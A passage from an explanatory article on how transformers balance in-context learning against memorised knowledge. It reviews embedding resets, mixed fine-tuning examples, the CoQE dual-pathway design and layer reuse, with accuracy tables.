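3. Repeat until training ends.

The error jumps after each reset, and the network has to relearn its vocabulary. The other layers can't rely on any particular vector to mean "dog", because no vector keeps its meaning for more than k steps. The researchers used k = 1,000 with RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer masked model, then adapted it to other languages with only 5 million tokens each. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 53.3 to 62.7 per cent, while accuracy in English fell from 86.1 to 85.1 per cent.

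In Anand and colleagues' noun-and-adjective task, active forgetting led to nearly perfect accuracy on unseen words, no matter how skewed the word frequencies were. But the network stopped relying on memory even for common words. That would be a serious loss in a language model, which needs memory to answer when the prompt lacks the necessary information, as it often does.

Temporary forgetting resets the embeddings every k steps for the first N steps, then lets training continue normally. After the last reset, common words appear often enough for the network to store their classes. The embeddings of rare words change little, so they still resemble the random vectors that the other layers have learned to handle.

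With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, ordinary training left accuracy on the rarest words near zero. Temporary forgetting made it almost perfect, and the network still used memory for common words. L2 regularisation did not help with rare or unseen words. Temporary forgetting needs tuning, because structural ICL survives only sometimes if N is too small, and the result resembles active forgetting if N is very large. Rare words might also move away from their random starting vectors if training continued for much longer.

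This is nearly ideal for common and rare words, but not for words whose meaning has changed. The researchers measured reliance on memory by putting nouns in adjective positions and vice versa. A network that uses memory for common words therefore ignores the prompt when it conflicts with that memory.

Resetting the vocabulary of a finished language model would destroy much of what it knows, so Anand and colleagues devised a temporary version for fine-tuning. At each step, they replaced the embeddings of about 10 per cent of the tokens in the batch with random ones, then restored the originals after the update. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large (about 774 million parameters) this way for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Accuracy on the "All X are Y" task with an unseen X rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on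 the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens far below chance. The task tests only one simple form of reasoning, and the researchers did not test whether the model forgot any facts.

### Mixing useful and useless examples

Malu and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts with worked examples and found that how well this preserved ICL depended on how closely the examples resembled the query. They trained four open models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, with up to five examples per prompt. They also tested writing database queries and another task that turns sentences into structured commands.

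Random examples encouraged the models to ignore the context. A translated sentence about fishing quotas is little help in translating one about budget policy, so a model reduces its error mainly by learning to translate using what is stored in its weights. In the translation experiments, the models' use of related examples declined steadily during training. When a test prompt contained a closely related example, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples.

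Always choosing the most similar examples caused the opposite problem. The translations in the prompt share many words with the right answer, so the model can reduce its error by copying from them and learns less of the task in its weights. It also gets little practice at recognising irrelevant examples. When asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, one model trained this way copied the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose" from an unrelated example.

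As a remedy, Malu and colleagues mixed random and similar examples. In their main experiments, half of the training prompts had random examples, a quarter had the most similar ones available, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two types, they also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the query and its correct answer.

The resulting models were among the best at translation whether or not the examples in the test prompt were closely related. They learned almost as much of the task in their weights as models trained with random examples. The main drawback is that preparing the data requires a search for similar examples and a second language model to write paraphrases, which took about 1.2 hours for 5,000 sentences.

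The evidence supports some parts of the recipe more strongly than others. Removing the paraphrases hurt performance with highly related examples, and removing the naturally similar examples hurt it with moderately related ones. But combining prompts that had only random examples with prompts that had only similar ones worked as well as the recipe without paraphrases. Mixing similar and random examples within one prompt may therefore add little, perhaps because the most similar examples available already vary in how similar they are.

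### Separate pathways for the prompt and the query

Another approach is to change the network so that stored and contextual information interfere less. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that Omniglot networks compute for the query. These vectors clustered clearly by character in networks good at in-weights learning (IWL), while in networks good at ICL they varied with the label the prompt gave the character. Networks rarely developed both patterns well.

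Their alternative, CoQE, turns the query into a vector φ(x) without any access to the context. A separate transformer processes the labelled examples. Each label j also has a vector v_j, and its score is the inner product

$$s_j=\langle v_j,\phi(x)\rangle$$

which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. If label j appears in the prompt, the transformer computes v_j from the examples. If it doesn't, the network uses a version of v_j stored in its weights. CoQE can therefore read new labels from the prompt and still recall labels that are absent from it.

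The table shows accuracy averaged over five training distributions, which differ in burstiness and Zipf exponent. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent on the ICL test and close to zero on the IWL test.

| Network | Parameters | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
| The same with L2 regularisation | 0.9 million | 63.2% | 53.2% |
| The same with temporary forgetting | 0.9 million | 50.5% | 39.7% |
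| Standard, 4 layers, larger image network | 2.0 million | 50.3% | 88.5% |
| CoQE | 2.0 million | 90.7% | 86.7% |

CoQE scored 40 percentage points higher in ICL than a standard network of the same size, and about two points lower in IWL. The IWL loss was greater on highly skewed data. With a Zipf exponent of 2, CoQE scored 67.9 per cent in IWL, compared with 99.1 per cent for the standard network.

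Separate pathways alone were not enough to keep both abilities, because the label vectors computed from the prompt tended to become copies of the stored ones during training. To counter this, the researchers added noise to the scores based on the prompt. Without noise, a CoQE network scored 55.1 per cent on ICL and 99.6 per cent on IWL. With their usual amount of noise, it scored 91.2 and 89.3 per cent. Some of the trade-off therefore remains, and the noise affects the balance. Adding noise to a standard transformer didn't help, so the network's design matters too.

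The ICL test also leaves out a possible conflict between the weights and the prompt. Suppose the weights pair character X with 23 and the prompt pairs it with 0. CoQE replaces its vector for label 0, but its stored vector for 23 still matches X. The test compares only the scores for 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the model would answer 0 or 23 if it could choose any label.

These runs covered only 2.4 million prompts, far fewer than the 2023 study of transience, so ICL might still decline later. The largest language model tested was GPT-2, which Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems while preventing the question from attending to the equations given before it. This version did much better than ordinary fine-tuning when the test replaced numbers with letters, as in "L + Y = E". L2 regularisation and temporary forgetting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, though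 the researchers note that temporary forgetting was designed for unseen tokens, which this task doesn't contain. CoQE also needs a prompt that divides neatly into context and question, and much ordinary text doesn't divide that way.

### Reusing layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways of building a deep network from a smaller set of layers. Depth growth starts with a shallow network and duplicates some of its layers during training, and the copies then develop independently. A looped network applies the same layers several times to each prompt, so it has fewer weights than an ordinary network of the same depth.

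In one of the longest tests of any remedy, they trained networks on Omniglot with fixed labels for 40 million steps, or about 1.3 billion prompts, and every prompt contained a match for the query. One network grew from four layers to 12, and another looped through the same four layers three times. Both kept more ICL than an ordinary 12-layer network but had less IWL, especially the looped one. ICL still rose early and then declined, so reusing layers slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

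The grown network ended up with about the same ICL and IWL as an ordinary four-layer network, so its advantage may come from starting shallow. But the effect of depth itself is uncertain, because 12-layer networks had more ICL than four-layer ones in Chen, Wang and colleagues' much shorter runs.

Kapl and colleagues also trained language models on 100 billion tokens, with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model for comparison. The grown model predicted worse than the ordinary model early in a document but better after about the first thousand tokens. Given eight worked examples, it was about 7 percentage points more accurate on school mathematics problems. It did as well as the ordinary model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and took about 26 per cent less computation to train. The looped model also gained more from context than the ordinary model, but predicted worse throughout the document.

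A likely reason for the grown model's advantage is that duplicating layers also duplicates useful attention heads. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Disabling induction heads also reduced performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. However, the researchers trained only one language model of each type and size and didn't test what these models do when the prompt contradicts a stored fact.

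### Stability, reliability and the cost of memorising

These remedies and the earlier changes to training data affect the competition between memory and context in different ways. Ku and colleagues explain that competition by how stable the answers are, how reliable the prompt is, and how hard each strategy is to learn. The table classifies each remedy by its main effect.

| Change | Main effect |
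|---|---|
| Several possible labels per character | Makes stored answers less stable |
| Resetting embeddings | Makes the meaning of stored vectors less stable |
| Identical images in the prompt and query | Makes the prompt a more reliable cue |
| Mixing related and random examples | Varies reliability, so the model has to judge relevance |
| Zipfian data | Makes common items cheap to memorise and rare ones expensive |
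| L2 regularisation | Makes memorising more expensive |
| Depth growth and looping | Make context use quicker to learn; looping also leaves fewer weights for memorising |
| Separate pathways | Reduce interference between the two strategies |

Resetting embeddings is unusual because it creates instability without changing the data. A developer can't make the capital of Australia change from one document to the next, but can change the vector that represents "Canberra". But the reset affects every token equally, so the network also loses useful stable associations. Temporary forgetting solves this by letting the network store common associations later.

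Changing only the training data has sometimes worked as well as these methods. The transformer trained on invented biographies kept both abilities, and accepted corrections, when its documents described each person twice without errors. But a few errors in the documents disrupted the balance between the two abilities, and Zipfian data only partly restored it.

Real text contains errors, and developers can't easily control how often each fact recurs in pretraining data. They have much more control over fine-tuning examples, and mixing related and random examples requires no change to the network, so it is probably the easiest of these remedies to adopt. Malu and colleagues tested it on the largest models discussed here. Researchers could find out whether it also helps with facts that have changed by adding examples that correct a fact the model has already learned, mixing them with irrelevant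 examples, and testing the model on corrections to other facts it has learned.
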